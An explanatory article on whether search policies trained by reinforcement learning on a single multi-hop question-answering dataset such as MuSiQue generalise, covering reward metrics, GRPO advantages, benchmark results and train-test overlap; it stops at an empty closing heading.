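# Does transfer from one multi-hop question-answering training set show that a search policy generalises?

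## What is a trained retrieval policy, and how is its transfer tested?

A retrieval policy, or search policy, is a language model trained to decide when to search a document collection, what to search for and when to answer. Researchers usually train it on multi-hop questions, which are meant to need two or more linked facts, each of which helps find the next. They give the model a search tool and train it on thousands of questions that have short reference answers. The model attempts each question several times, and reinforcement learning makes the better attempts more likely, without using examples of good searches.

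Several groups have reported that a policy trained this way on one dataset also does well on others. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on MuSiQue, a set of about 20,000 multi-hop questions, and tested them on MuSiQue and three other benchmarks. They concluded that the models had learned an ability to reason with search that is "independent of specific knowledge or multi-hop patterns". How well the test scores support this broad conclusion depends on what the policy does, what the training rewards, and how much the other benchmarks have in common with the training set.

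### One question through the loop

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy from a 7-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They include a rollout, which is the policy's complete attempt at a question. The question asked for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The policy first wrote a line of reasoning about what it had to find, then a query about the fragrance between two markers that open and close a search. At the closing marker, a program outside the model stops generation, sends the query to a retriever and pastes the returned passages into the text. The model then continues writing.

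The first passage named Britney Spears. She is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links one hop to the next, so the policy next searched for her birthplace. A biographical passage gave it as McComb, Mississippi. The policy then ran an unnecessary third search, on McComb, and gave the right answer.

The model needs the previous passage to write the query about Spears, unless it already knows who launched Curious. The facts a model can state without searching are its parametric memory, which can be wrong. When Jin and colleagues asked a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search tool the same question, it named Beyoncé instead of Spears and answered Houston.

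A rollout ends when the policy writes an answer or uses up its budget of actions, which is four in Search-R1. In most of these studies, the policy searches Wiki-18, a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia that *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) describes as 21 million passages of fewer than 100 words each. The retriever compares the query with every passage and returns the closest matches, three in Search-R1 and five in ReSearch.

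Chen and colleagues also print a less tidy trace from training, in which the question asks who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The first search returned a different Martín Ramírez. The policy wrote that it had made a mistake and added "political party" to the query. In the abridged passages, the new search still turns up no mention of Pech, yet the policy settled on Mexico's Labor Party, looked up the Mexican election and correctly answered Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Any other Mexican party would have led to the same answer. The training signal depends only on the final answer and, in ReSearch, on whether the rollout keeps to the required format, so it would be the same whether or not the policy had identified the right party.

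### Three ways to score an answer

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer after normalising case, articles and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If a question has several reference answers, the highest score is used.

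Chen and colleagues also use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, as a judge. They give it the question, the reference answers and the policy's answer, and ask for a short rationale and a verdict on whether the policy's answer has the same meaning as the reference answers.

Suppose the reference is "Barack Obama" and the policy answers "President Barack Obama", a pair that *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses to illustrate word overlap. EM is 0. Two of the answer's three words match, so P = 2/3, and the answer contains the whole reference, so R = 1. F1 is therefore 0.8. A judge that follows its instructions marks the answer correct. But F1 can also give partial credit to wrong answers. On the Curious question, "Jackson, Mississippi" earns an F1 of 0.5, while EM is 0 and a judge should mark it incorrect.

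Scores depend heavily on the metric. One of Chen and colleagues' untrained comparison systems, which retrieves once and then answers, scored 31.9% on HotpotQA by EM and 49.6% by the judge for the same answers. A policy can therefore raise its EM score just by learning to phrase answers as the references do. The judge's input doesn't include the retrieved passages, so none of the three metrics measures whether the policy found the evidence.

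### How scores become training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind ReSearch and one of two that Search-R1 tries. The other, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with other rollouts for the same question. If rollout i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

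A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Both ReSearch and the GRPO version of Search-R1 use groups of five. Search-R1 rewards EM alone. ReSearch rewards token F1, with a floor of 0.1 for an answer that shares no word with the reference but comes in the right format. Here are five invented rollouts for the Curious question under both rewards:

| Final answer | EM reward | Advantage | F1 reward with floor | Advantage |
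|---|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.22 | 1 | +1.04 |
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.22 | 1 | +1.04 |
| McComb | 0 | −0.82 | 0.67 | +0.26 |
| Houston, Texas | 0 | −0.82 | 0.1 | −1.05 |
| No answer | 0 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.29 |

Under EM, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49 = 1.22. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the standard deviation differ; dividing by four instead of five when calculating it would shrink every advantage by about a tenth. The rollout with the half-right answer "McComb" has a negative advantage under EM, so training pushes the policy away from it, but a positive advantage under F1, which pushes the policy towards it.

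Every token the policy wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so the needless third search in the Curious rollout receives the same advantage as the two searches that found the answer. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. A clip limits the incentive to change the policy much in any one update, and the KL term penalises drift from the starting model.

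If all five rollouts score 0, every r_i equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantages to zero; adding a small constant to the divisor has the same effect. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient, which leaves only the KL penalty, if there is one. The same happens when all five answers are correct, or when all five are wrong but well-formed and each receives the 0.1 floor.

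The rollouts for a question often all receive the same reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of solving the question and G is the number of rollouts (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026). For five rollouts, that is about 6% when p is 0.5 and 59% when p is 0.1 or 0.9. In effect, a policy trained on MuSiQue learns mostly from the questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

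### Why training ignores the retrieved text

A rollout contains both text the model wrote and passages the retriever supplied. If training treated them alike, it would make the model more likely to reproduce Wikipedia text from good rollouts and less likely to reproduce Wikipedia text from bad ones. Search-R1 and ReSearch therefore mask the passages, giving each generated token a weight of 1 in the loss and each retrieved token a weight of 0. The passages stay in the context, so they still influence what the model generates.

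Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training with and without it. For the 7-billion-parameter base model under PPO, average EM over seven benchmarks was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without. The gap was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, at 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without, and the unmasked version did slightly better on two of the benchmarks.

Masking also affects whether a policy improves by storing facts. It removes the direct pressure to memorise passages, but some indirect pressure probably remains. In the Curious trace, the policy restated in its own reasoning that Spears was born in McComb, and those words count in the loss.

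### The seven benchmarks

Most studies draw their tests from the same seven datasets. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024) packaged them in a common format in *FlashRAG*, and their sizes are listed below. For MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the "test" set is the development set. Trivedi and colleagues describe how these three were created, and *RPO* (2025) and *Invar-RAG* (2024) do the same for the single-hop sets.

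| Benchmark | How the questions were made | Hops | Usual test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Linked single-hop questions, filtered and then reworded by crowdworkers | 2–4 | 2,417 |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers wrote them from Wikipedia passages | 2 | 7,405 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Hand-written rules combined facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata | 2 or 4 | 12,576 |
| Bamboogle | Researchers wrote them by hand, keeping those a popular search engine failed on | 2 | 125 |
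| Natural Questions (NQ) | Real Google queries; annotators found the answers in Wikipedia | Mostly 1 | 3,610 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts wrote them | Mostly 1 | 11,313 |
| PopQA | Templates filled with facts from Wikidata | 1 | 14,267 |

MuSiQue is the training set in the experiments most relevant here. A typical two-hop question asks who succeeded the first President of Namibia. The bridge entity is Sam Nujoma, and the answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Trivedi and colleagues built the dataset by joining pairs of existing questions in which the answer to one appears in the other. They used trained models to filter out pairs where the later question was easy to answer with the bridge entity removed. Of the 19,938 training questions, 14,376 have two hops, 4,387 have three and 1,175 have four.

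Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue as a reading test that supplies 20 paragraphs with each question. Chen and colleagues keep the questions but remove the paragraphs and make the policy search all of Wikipedia. The questions, however, were filtered for the original reading test.

The seven sets contain 51,713 questions in total, and studies often report an unweighted average of the seven scores. Bamboogle therefore gets one seventh of the weight in that average, even though it has about 0.2% of the questions.

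### What "out-of-domain" means here

In this literature, a benchmark is out-of-domain if the policy did not train on its training questions, so the same benchmark can be in-domain for one policy and out-of-domain for another. Search-R1 trains on NQ and HotpotQA, so MuSiQue counts as out-of-domain; *REX-RAG* (2025) uses the same split. ReSearch trains on MuSiQue, which makes HotpotQA out-of-domain. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, also train on MuSiQue and call the other six benchmarks "strictly out-of-distribution".

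A transfer test compares the trained policy on such a benchmark with an untrained baseline, which is the same model with the same search tool before reinforcement learning. Jayadas and colleagues report that baseline. Chen and colleagues instead compare their policies with hand-designed retrieval methods run on untrained models, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the search loop itself.

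The test questions have different authors, different phrasing and sometimes a different number of hops, so a policy that had learned only the quirks of MuSiQue's wording should do poorly on PopQA's templates or on questions people typed into Google. But these differences are much smaller than the term "out-of-domain" suggests.

The models may already know the facts they retrieve. Wiki-18 dates from 2018 and the Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so the collection cannot contain events from after the models' original training. A test of new facts would need documents that the models could not have learned from.

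Chen and colleagues use the same Wikipedia passages and the same retriever for training and testing. Jayadas and colleagues do too, and they also keep the prompt identical. A policy that has adapted to how its retriever responds to queries therefore keeps that advantage on every benchmark. Moving the policy to medical papers, a company's files or the live web would be a different test.

The task also varies little across the seven benchmarks. Each requires a short factual answer that a program can compare with a reference. None requires the policy to weigh conflicting sources, write a report or recognise that the documents hold no answer. Trivedi and colleagues built a version of MuSiQue that pairs each question with an unanswerable counterpart, but the usual suite does not include it.

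## What have experiments with a single training set found?

The claim that training on one dataset is enough for a search policy to generalise goes back to the ReSearch experiments of March 2025. Chen and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions at 7 and 32 billion parameters, with two passes through MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions. They tested transfer on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, none of which was used in training.

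### What ReSearch gained

The baselines are four methods run on untrained models of the same size. One answers from parametric memory, and one retrieves once before answering. The other two retrieve several times. Iter-RetGen alternates between retrieving and writing an answer, while IRCoT uses each reasoning step to guide the next retrieval. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned policy with the best of the four on each benchmark. Scores are percentages.

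| Benchmark | Best baseline, EM | ReSearch, EM | Gain | Best baseline, judged | ReSearch, judged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (trained on) | 8.7 | 22.3 | +13.6 | 16.1 | 33.4 | +17.3 |
| HotpotQA | 34.4 | 43.5 | +9.2 | 52.2 | 63.6 | +11.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.9 | 47.6 | +19.7 | 31.9 | 54.2 | +22.4 |
| Bamboogle | 24.8 | 42.4 | +17.6 | 36.8 | 54.4 | +17.6 |

The gains average 15.0 points in EM and 17.2 in judged accuracy. Chen and colleagues report averages of 15.81 and 17.56, which don't match their table, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. On the three unseen benchmarks alone, the gains average 15.5 and 17.1, so the result doesn't depend on MuSiQue.

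Judged accuracy rises at least as much as EM on every benchmark. Learning only to phrase answers like the references would raise EM but hardly change judged accuracy, so phrasing alone is a poor explanation for the gains.

### Why did 2WikiMultiHopQA gain more than MuSiQue?

After training only on MuSiQue, the policy gained about 20 points in EM on 2WikiMultiHopQA and about 14 on MuSiQue. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the policy generalises, because a policy that had mostly learned the peculiarities of MuSiQue should improve most on MuSiQue.

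But which benchmark improved more depends on how one measures improvement. The policy scored 2.6 times as high as the best baseline on MuSiQue, which is much harder, and 1.7 times as high on 2WikiMultiHopQA. If many 2WikiMultiHopQA questions need only modestly better searching, the same new skill will produce more correct answers there than on MuSiQue.

The baselines also did surprisingly badly on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.76% from memory and 25.78% after one retrieval, and even the best baseline scored only about two points higher than the model did from memory. Part of the large gain may therefore reflect how poorly the baselines use retrieved passages on this benchmark.

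The pattern doesn't hold at 32 billion parameters, where the instruction-tuned policy gained 11.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 13.9 on MuSiQue. It scored lower than its smaller counterpart on 2WikiMultiHopQA (44.9% against 47.6%) but higher on the other three benchmarks.

In *StepSearch*, another group (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) retested the released 7-billion-parameter ReSearch policies under their own settings, which included three passages per search instead of five. The instruction-tuned policy scored 35.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18.4% on MuSiQue, down from 47.6% and 22.3%. The group also ran three of the same kinds of untrained baseline: answering from memory, retrieving once, and IRCoT. The policy beat the best of these by 10.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11.2 on MuSiQue. The gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which the policy never trained on, is still clear but no longer larger than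 the gain on MuSiQue, its training set.

### A smaller model, three rewards and three seeds

ReSearch did not show whether the result depends on a fairly large model, and it had no untrained baseline to separate the effect of training from that of the search loop. In September 2026, Jayadas and colleagues addressed both points. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a newer model with roughly a ninth as many parameters, on MuSiQue alone. They compared three rewards: ReSearch's F1 with its floor, F1 without the floor, and Search-R1's exact match. They ran each reward with three different seeds and kept everything else fixed.

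They saved a checkpoint every ten steps and scored it on all seven benchmarks. Their compute budget limited the three seeds to 180, 230 and 312 steps, so they made their main comparison between checkpoints up to step 180, which they call the matched horizon. The untrained baseline averaged 0.092 in EM. The trained runs scored as follows, with each range covering three seeds:

| Reward | Seven benchmarks, up to step 180 | Seven benchmarks, full length of run | Six benchmarks without MuSiQue, full length of run |
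|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 0.292–0.322 | 0.309–0.322 | 0.340–0.356 |
| F1 alone | 0.283–0.318 | 0.291–0.352 | 0.323–0.383 |
| Exact match | 0.249–0.301 | 0.264–0.318 | 0.296–0.352 |

At the matched horizon, the weakest of the nine runs reached 0.249 and the strongest 0.322. The best run overall, with F1 alone, reached 0.352 at step 310 and was still improving when the budget ran out. Each score is the highest that any of a run's many checkpoints achieved on the test questions, so all are somewhat inflated, but the rise from 0.092 is far too large to come from choosing the best checkpoint.

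The measurements seem sound. Jayadas and colleagues ran published 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 policies through the same evaluation, and the scores were within 2.5 points of the published ones.

The exact-match reward produced the lowest scores at every seed up to step 180, even though the test also used exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that a model this small gives an exact answer so rarely that every rollout in many groups scores zero, and the model learns nothing from those groups. They did not log the spread of rewards within groups, which would have tested this explanation. The result means that the training set alone doesn't determine how much a policy improves on other datasets.

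The seven-benchmark average includes MuSiQue, which is no test of transfer. The last column of the table leaves it out, using the scores for each benchmark in the paper's appendix. For the best run, the average over the other six is

(0.363 + 0.531 + 0.370 + 0.359 + 0.285 + 0.392) / 6 = 0.383.

Leaving out MuSiQue raises the average because its score, 0.161, is the lowest of the seven. The paper doesn't give the untrained model's score on each benchmark, so the exact gain on the other six is unknown. The untrained model's average on those six was at most 0.092 × 7/6, or about 0.107, which is the value if it scored zero on MuSiQue. The best run therefore gained at least 0.275 on benchmarks it had not trained on, and the weakest run at least 0.188.

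Three of those six benchmarks consist mostly of single-hop questions, where one good search is often enough. The best run averaged 0.421 on these and 0.345 on the three multi-hop sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. By the same reasoning, its gain on the multi-hop sets was at least 0.129, even if the untrained model got nothing right on any other benchmark. The gain was probably much higher, since the untrained model's overall score of 0.092 is unlikely to have come entirely from multi-hop questions.

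Jayadas and colleagues call the rise on the six benchmarks "generalisation rather than memorisation". If the datasets don't overlap, the policy can't have memorised answers to the benchmark questions, but that doesn't show it learned a general search skill. A model that learns to finish its rollouts and give a short answer would also improve on every benchmark. This model could have improved a lot that way, since more than 70% of its rollouts at the first training step produced no valid answer.

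### Two more policies trained on one dataset

In *S³-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) also trained on MuSiQue, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their reward averages EM and evidence coverage, which is the share of a question's needed documents that the policy retrieved. Their full method adds synthetic questions written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the version without them better isolates the effect of the original training set.

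In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained their multi-hop policies on HotpotQA's 90,447 questions. They compared ordinary GRPO with Tree-GRPO, a variant in which several rollouts branch from a shared beginning. When one branch succeeds and another fails, the difference indicates which search or line of reasoning helped.

The table shows EM in per cent before and after training. The "before" scores come from an instruction-tuned model that could also search repeatedly.

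| Study and method | Trained on | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 7B, no synthetic questions | MuSiQue | 1.5 → 31.7 | 7.9 → 44.1 | 8.3 → 47.5 | – |
| Ji and colleagues, 7B, GRPO | HotpotQA | 11.3 → 19.1 | 27.9 → 42.5 | 25.3 → 40.7 | 28.8 → 43.2 |
| Ji and colleagues, 7B, Tree-GRPO | HotpotQA | 11.3 → 20.2 | 27.9 → 44.6 | 25.3 → 42.3 | 28.8 → 44.0 |
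| Ji and colleagues, 1.5B, GRPO | HotpotQA | 1.9 → 2.2 | 7.3 → 14.6 | 8.0 → 24.4 | 11.2 → 4.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter policies improved on every benchmark, whichever dataset they trained on. In both studies, the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA was again larger than the gain on the training set, though by at most a point in the HotpotQA experiments.

The large gains in the first row need some discounting. Goel and colleagues average over eight sampled answers per question, and their untrained model scored only 9.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA when it answered from memory. The same model scored 25.8% in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Such a low score suggests that the model often lost marks for reasons other than ignorance, such as answering in the wrong form. With search, the untrained model answered 8.3% of questions correctly on an average attempt, but it answered 40.0% correctly at least once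 in eight attempts. Training raised the 40.0% to 66.3%. Much of the improvement therefore came from answering more reliably the questions that the model could already answer occasionally.

Goel and colleagues also measured coverage, or whether the policy found the evidence, which tests a search policy more directly than answer scores do. Coverage rose from 24.3% to 60.5% on MuSiQue, from 41.1% to 77.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 36.5% to 72.1% on HotpotQA. They also retrained the Search-R1 method on MuSiQue without a reward for coverage, and it reached 53.8% on MuSiQue, 73.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 56.3% on HotpotQA. Rewarding answers alone was therefore enough to improve retrieval on datasets the policy had not trained on.

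On HotpotQA, however, a single search with the unmodified question found 72.5% of the evidence, slightly more than the trained policy found with up to five searches. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a single search found 62.3% and the trained policy found about 15 percentage points more. The 2WikiMultiHopQA result is therefore better evidence that a skill of searching in several steps carried over.

In the last row, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score after ordinary GRPO tripled on 2WikiMultiHopQA, barely moved on MuSiQue and fell on Bamboogle. The Bamboogle fall is only nine answers, but Ji and colleagues report difficulty getting this model to search over several turns at all with ordinary GRPO. They saw something similar when they allowed a 3-billion-parameter model only two rollouts per question. Its score rose from 19.1% to 25.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but fell on the other three benchmarks, including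 HotpotQA, which it had trained on. The model scored almost as high on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 24.4%, without any search tool.

A policy can evidently improve a lot on 2WikiMultiHopQA without learning to search in several steps. This weakens any argument based only on that benchmark, including one based on the most striking number in the ReSearch table. Tree-GRPO did improve the 1.5-billion-parameter model on all four benchmarks, though only from 11.2% to 13.6% on Bamboogle.

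### Policies trained on two datasets

Other groups draw much the same conclusion from policies trained on two datasets. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on about 170,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and report average relative improvements of 41% and 20% over retrieval baselines for two models. These averages include results on the same two datasets. Because the training mixed single-hop and multi-hop questions, the averages also can't show which dataset produced the improvement on the other benchmarks.

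*PiCA* (2026) still uses this split and lists the other five benchmarks, including MuSiQue, as out-of-domain. But its method also relies on a reward model trained on about 60,000 search records built from MuSiQue. The policy isn't trained on MuSiQue's questions, but the reward model used to train it is, so MuSiQue is not fully out-of-domain for this method.

In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained on 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and treated MuSiQue and Bamboogle as out-of-domain. They concluded that the policy "effectively learns retrieval and integrates it with reasoning". Their results look quite different from ReSearch's, however. When they trained one of Meta's Llama models, its judged gains over ReARTeR, a method that explores many possible search paths for each question, run on the same model, were 31 points on HotpotQA and 26 on 2WikiMultiHopQA,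 but only 6 on Bamboogle and 3 on MuSiQue.

MuSiQue is hard for every method, which may explain the small gain there. That explanation works less well for Bamboogle, where the baseline already answered 48% of the questions correctly. The simplest explanation for both results is that part of what the policy learned was specific to the two training datasets. The baseline may also have been unusually strong on the unseen benchmarks. Comparing the trained policy with the untrained one would help distinguish between these two explanations.

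Song and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on HotpotQA, on 2WikiMultiHopQA and on a mixture of the two, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. On Bamboogle, the HotpotQA policy scored 50.4%, the 2WikiMultiHopQA policy 32.8% and the mixture policy 52.8%. The HotpotQA policy even beat the 2WikiMultiHopQA policy on 2WikiMultiHopQA's own test questions, by 54.3% to 47.5%. Song and colleagues suggest that the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions vary too little and that the policy overfitted to them. Good transfer from one training set therefore doesn't show that a policy trained on a different one would transfer as well.

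Training on Natural Questions alone also seems to be too little preparation for multi-hop questions. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that policies trained this way get strong single-hop results but show "limited generalization to multi-hop reasoning". Adding HotpotQA to the training data raised one 3-billion-parameter policy's average score from 0.332 to 0.360. Some of that increase probably comes from HotpotQA's own test questions, which count towards the average.

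Wang and colleagues report a contrasting result. They trained 3-billion-parameter policies on questions built from MuSiQue and compared them with released Search-R1 policies. On HotpotQA, their instruction-tuned policy scored 34.5% and Search-R1's scored 30.4%, although Search-R1 had trained on HotpotQA and theirs had not. Their policy also scored higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. This shows that a policy doesn't always need to train on a benchmark to do well on it. But Wang and colleagues also rewarded useful queries and newly found evidence, and penalised repeated retrieval, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from training on MuSiQue.

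### From higher scores to transferable reasoning

Chen and colleagues move from the scores to the conclusion in a few sentences. Written out in full, the inference looks like this:

1. The policy trained on questions from one dataset and no others.
2. It scores higher on other benchmarks than the same model did before training.
3. Those benchmarks are separate enough from the training set that the policy could not have learned their answers during training.
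4. The policy scores higher because it has become better at finding the evidence and combining it.
5. Reinforcement learning with search caused this improvement.
6. The improvement appears on questions about different facts and with differently linked hops, so it doesn't depend on particular facts or on one way of linking them.
7. The policy has therefore learned a transferable ability to reason with search, one that is "independent of specific knowledge or multi-hop patterns".

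The experiments give good support for higher scores on unseen benchmarks. The coverage measurements of Goel and colleagues also support better retrieval, at least on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The rest of the inference needs evidence that higher scores can't supply, because several other explanations predict higher scores too. More than one of them may be true of the same policy:

- The test benchmarks share facts, passages or source questions with the training set, so the policy has already met part of the test.
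- The model holds many of the answers in its parametric memory, and training makes it better at producing them.
- The policy reaches correct answers by shortcuts that skip one or more of the intended hops.
- Training teaches the model to use the search format, finish its rollouts and give short answers, which raises its score on every benchmark without making it a better searcher.
- The model could already search well before reinforcement learning, and a better prompt or some supervised training would bring out the same behaviour.
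- A lucky seed or a checkpoint chosen on the test questions accounts for part of the measured gain.
- Some of the test sets are so small that a handful of questions can create or hide a difference between two policies.
- The policy has learned a real skill, but one that works only for short factual questions, a familiar retriever and Wikipedia.

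## How separate are the test benchmarks from the training set?

A policy trained only on MuSiQue has not seen the other benchmarks' training questions, but it may have seen some of their content, because datasets with no questions in common can still ask about the same facts or draw on the same passages. The kind of overlap affects what the policy could carry over. The table below shows how an invented test question could overlap with the MuSiQue question about who succeeded the first President of Namibia.

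| What the two share | Invented test question | What the policy could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question | Who followed Namibia's first president in office? | The answer, and the searches that found it |
| Sub-question | Who was the first president of Namibia? | The name Sam Nujoma, or a query that finds it |
| Answer | Who was president of Namibia in 2010? | A readiness to answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba" |
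| Supporting passage | In what year was Sam Nujoma born? | A query that brings up the biography, or facts from it |
| Relation or template | Who succeeded the first President of Ghana? | A routine: find the office-holder, then the successor |
| Corpus | Any question answered from Wiki-18 | Queries that suit this collection and its retriever |
| Answer style | Any question whose answer is a name, date or place | Short answers in the expected form |

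Shared questions, answers and passages threaten the transfer claim most directly, because a policy could benefit from them just by remembering particular facts or queries. Shared relations are harder to judge, because a policy that has learned to look up an office-holder and then a successor has learned something useful, but much narrower than reasoning with search in general. The usual benchmarks all have the same, or nearly the same, corpus and answer style.

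### Natural Questions supplied some of MuSiQue's hops

Trivedi and colleagues took the single-hop questions for MuSiQue from five existing datasets: SQuAD, Natural Questions, MLQA, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. In SQuAD and MLQA, crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. T-REx pairs facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, with sentences that express them. Zero Shot RE turns relations between entities into questions.

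Jayadas and colleagues count Natural Questions among the six benchmarks that are strictly out-of-distribution for their MuSiQue-trained policy. Its questions differ in form from MuSiQue's, but some of MuSiQue's hops came from Natural Questions, so it is not a fully independent test.

How serious this is depends on which Natural Questions entries went into MuSiQue. Google kept the answers to the original test set private, so the 3,610 test questions in the usual suite come from the original development set. It isn't clear whether Trivedi and colleagues used that set, the training set or both. If they used the development set, some of the 3,610 could appear almost word for word as hops in MuSiQue's training questions. Even if they used only the training set, which should exclude the test questions themselves, MuSiQue could still contain paraphrases of them.

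### How common are paraphrases?

Paraphrases of training questions were very common in the Natural Questions test set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the dataset's 3,610 test questions with its 79,168 training questions. For 63.6% of the test questions, the answer also appeared in the training set. To find repeated questions, they took a random sample of 1,000 test questions and listed up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each. Three annotators read the lists and found that 32.5% of the sampled questions had a paraphrase in the training set, usually differing by only a word or two. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" was in the test set, and the training set had the same question with "does" instead of "plays".

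Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on the repeated and new questions. The table shows the exact-match scores on Natural Questions, in per cent.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 retrieved passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Dense Passage Retrieval, which extracts answers from passages | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
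| BART, which answers from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The copying system can only return answers from its training set, yet it scored as well overall as BART, a trained language model. Even Fusion-in-Decoder, the strongest system, correctly answered only about a third of the questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training.

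Memorisation doesn't account for the whole fall. As Lewis and colleagues point out, frequent answers such as countries and public figures are more likely to recur, so the questions without overlap may be harder. These systems also learned to reproduce the reference answers, while a search policy gets only a score for its own answer. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how much a MuSiQue-trained policy benefits from overlap. They do show that a random split of one dataset can produce a test set that overlaps heavily with the training set.

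### MuSiQue's leakage rule

Trivedi and colleagues chose MuSiQue's splits and removed questions so that no training question overlapped with a development or test question. They counted two multi-hop questions as overlapping if the questions shared a single-hop question, an answer to a single-hop question, or a supporting paragraph.

The rule compares MuSiQue's training questions only with MuSiQue's own development and test questions, not with the test questions of Natural Questions, HotpotQA or any other dataset. As a result, the benchmark that these studies call in-domain is better protected against shared facts than the ones they call out-of-domain.

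The 7-billion-parameter ReSearch policy beat the best baseline on MuSiQue's development set by 13.6 points in EM. It can't have done so by remembering the hops it trained on, because none of them are in the development questions. A policy can evidently improve a good deal without shared hops, which makes the MuSiQue scores more informative than they look. However, the rule separating the two sets covers only the annotated paragraphs. A search policy can retrieve anything in Wikipedia, so it may come across the evidence for a development question while working on a training question.

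The rule also doesn't prevent overlap when a policy is trained on Natural Questions and tested on MuSiQue. *HindSearch* (2026) uses the same two training sets as Search-R1 and describes the other five benchmarks as zero-shot. Some of its Natural Questions training examples may be hops in MuSiQue's development questions. Researchers could easily check this, because the MuSiQue release includes a file of the single-hop questions behind its development and test sets.

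*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) looked for passages from the Natural Questions training data in other datasets. It found at least one in 97.8% of MuSiQue's question groups, compared with 29.5% of HotpotQA's. Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs, most of them distractors, and 26.6% of the dataset's passages matched. If the matches were scattered at random, a set of 20 would have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.734²⁰) of containing at least one. The 97.8% therefore adds little information to the 26.6%, and neither figure measures how many questions are shared.

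### Relations that come from Wikidata

MuSiQue draws on Wikidata through T-REx, and 2WikiMultiHopQA and PopQA also draw on Wikidata. All three datasets may therefore ask about the same relations, such as a film's director or a person's place of birth, and may even use some of the same facts.

This is only a possibility for now, but researchers could check it by labelling each hop in MuSiQue's training questions with its relation and counting how many test questions use a relation that also occurs in training. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, they could also count ordered pairs of relations, such as director followed by place of birth. A test question that combines two familiar relations in a new order would test flexible search better than one that repeats a familiar pair.

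Shared relations could help explain why the smaller ReSearch policy gained so much on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but an experiment by Song and colleagues suggests their effect would be limited. Training on 2WikiMultiHopQA exposed their policy to that dataset's own relations and templates, yet it did worse on the dataset's test questions than their policy trained on HotpotQA. If familiar relations were the main source of improvement, the policy trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA should have done better. The comparison uses one training run per dataset, so it is only modest evidence.

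### New questions with old evidence

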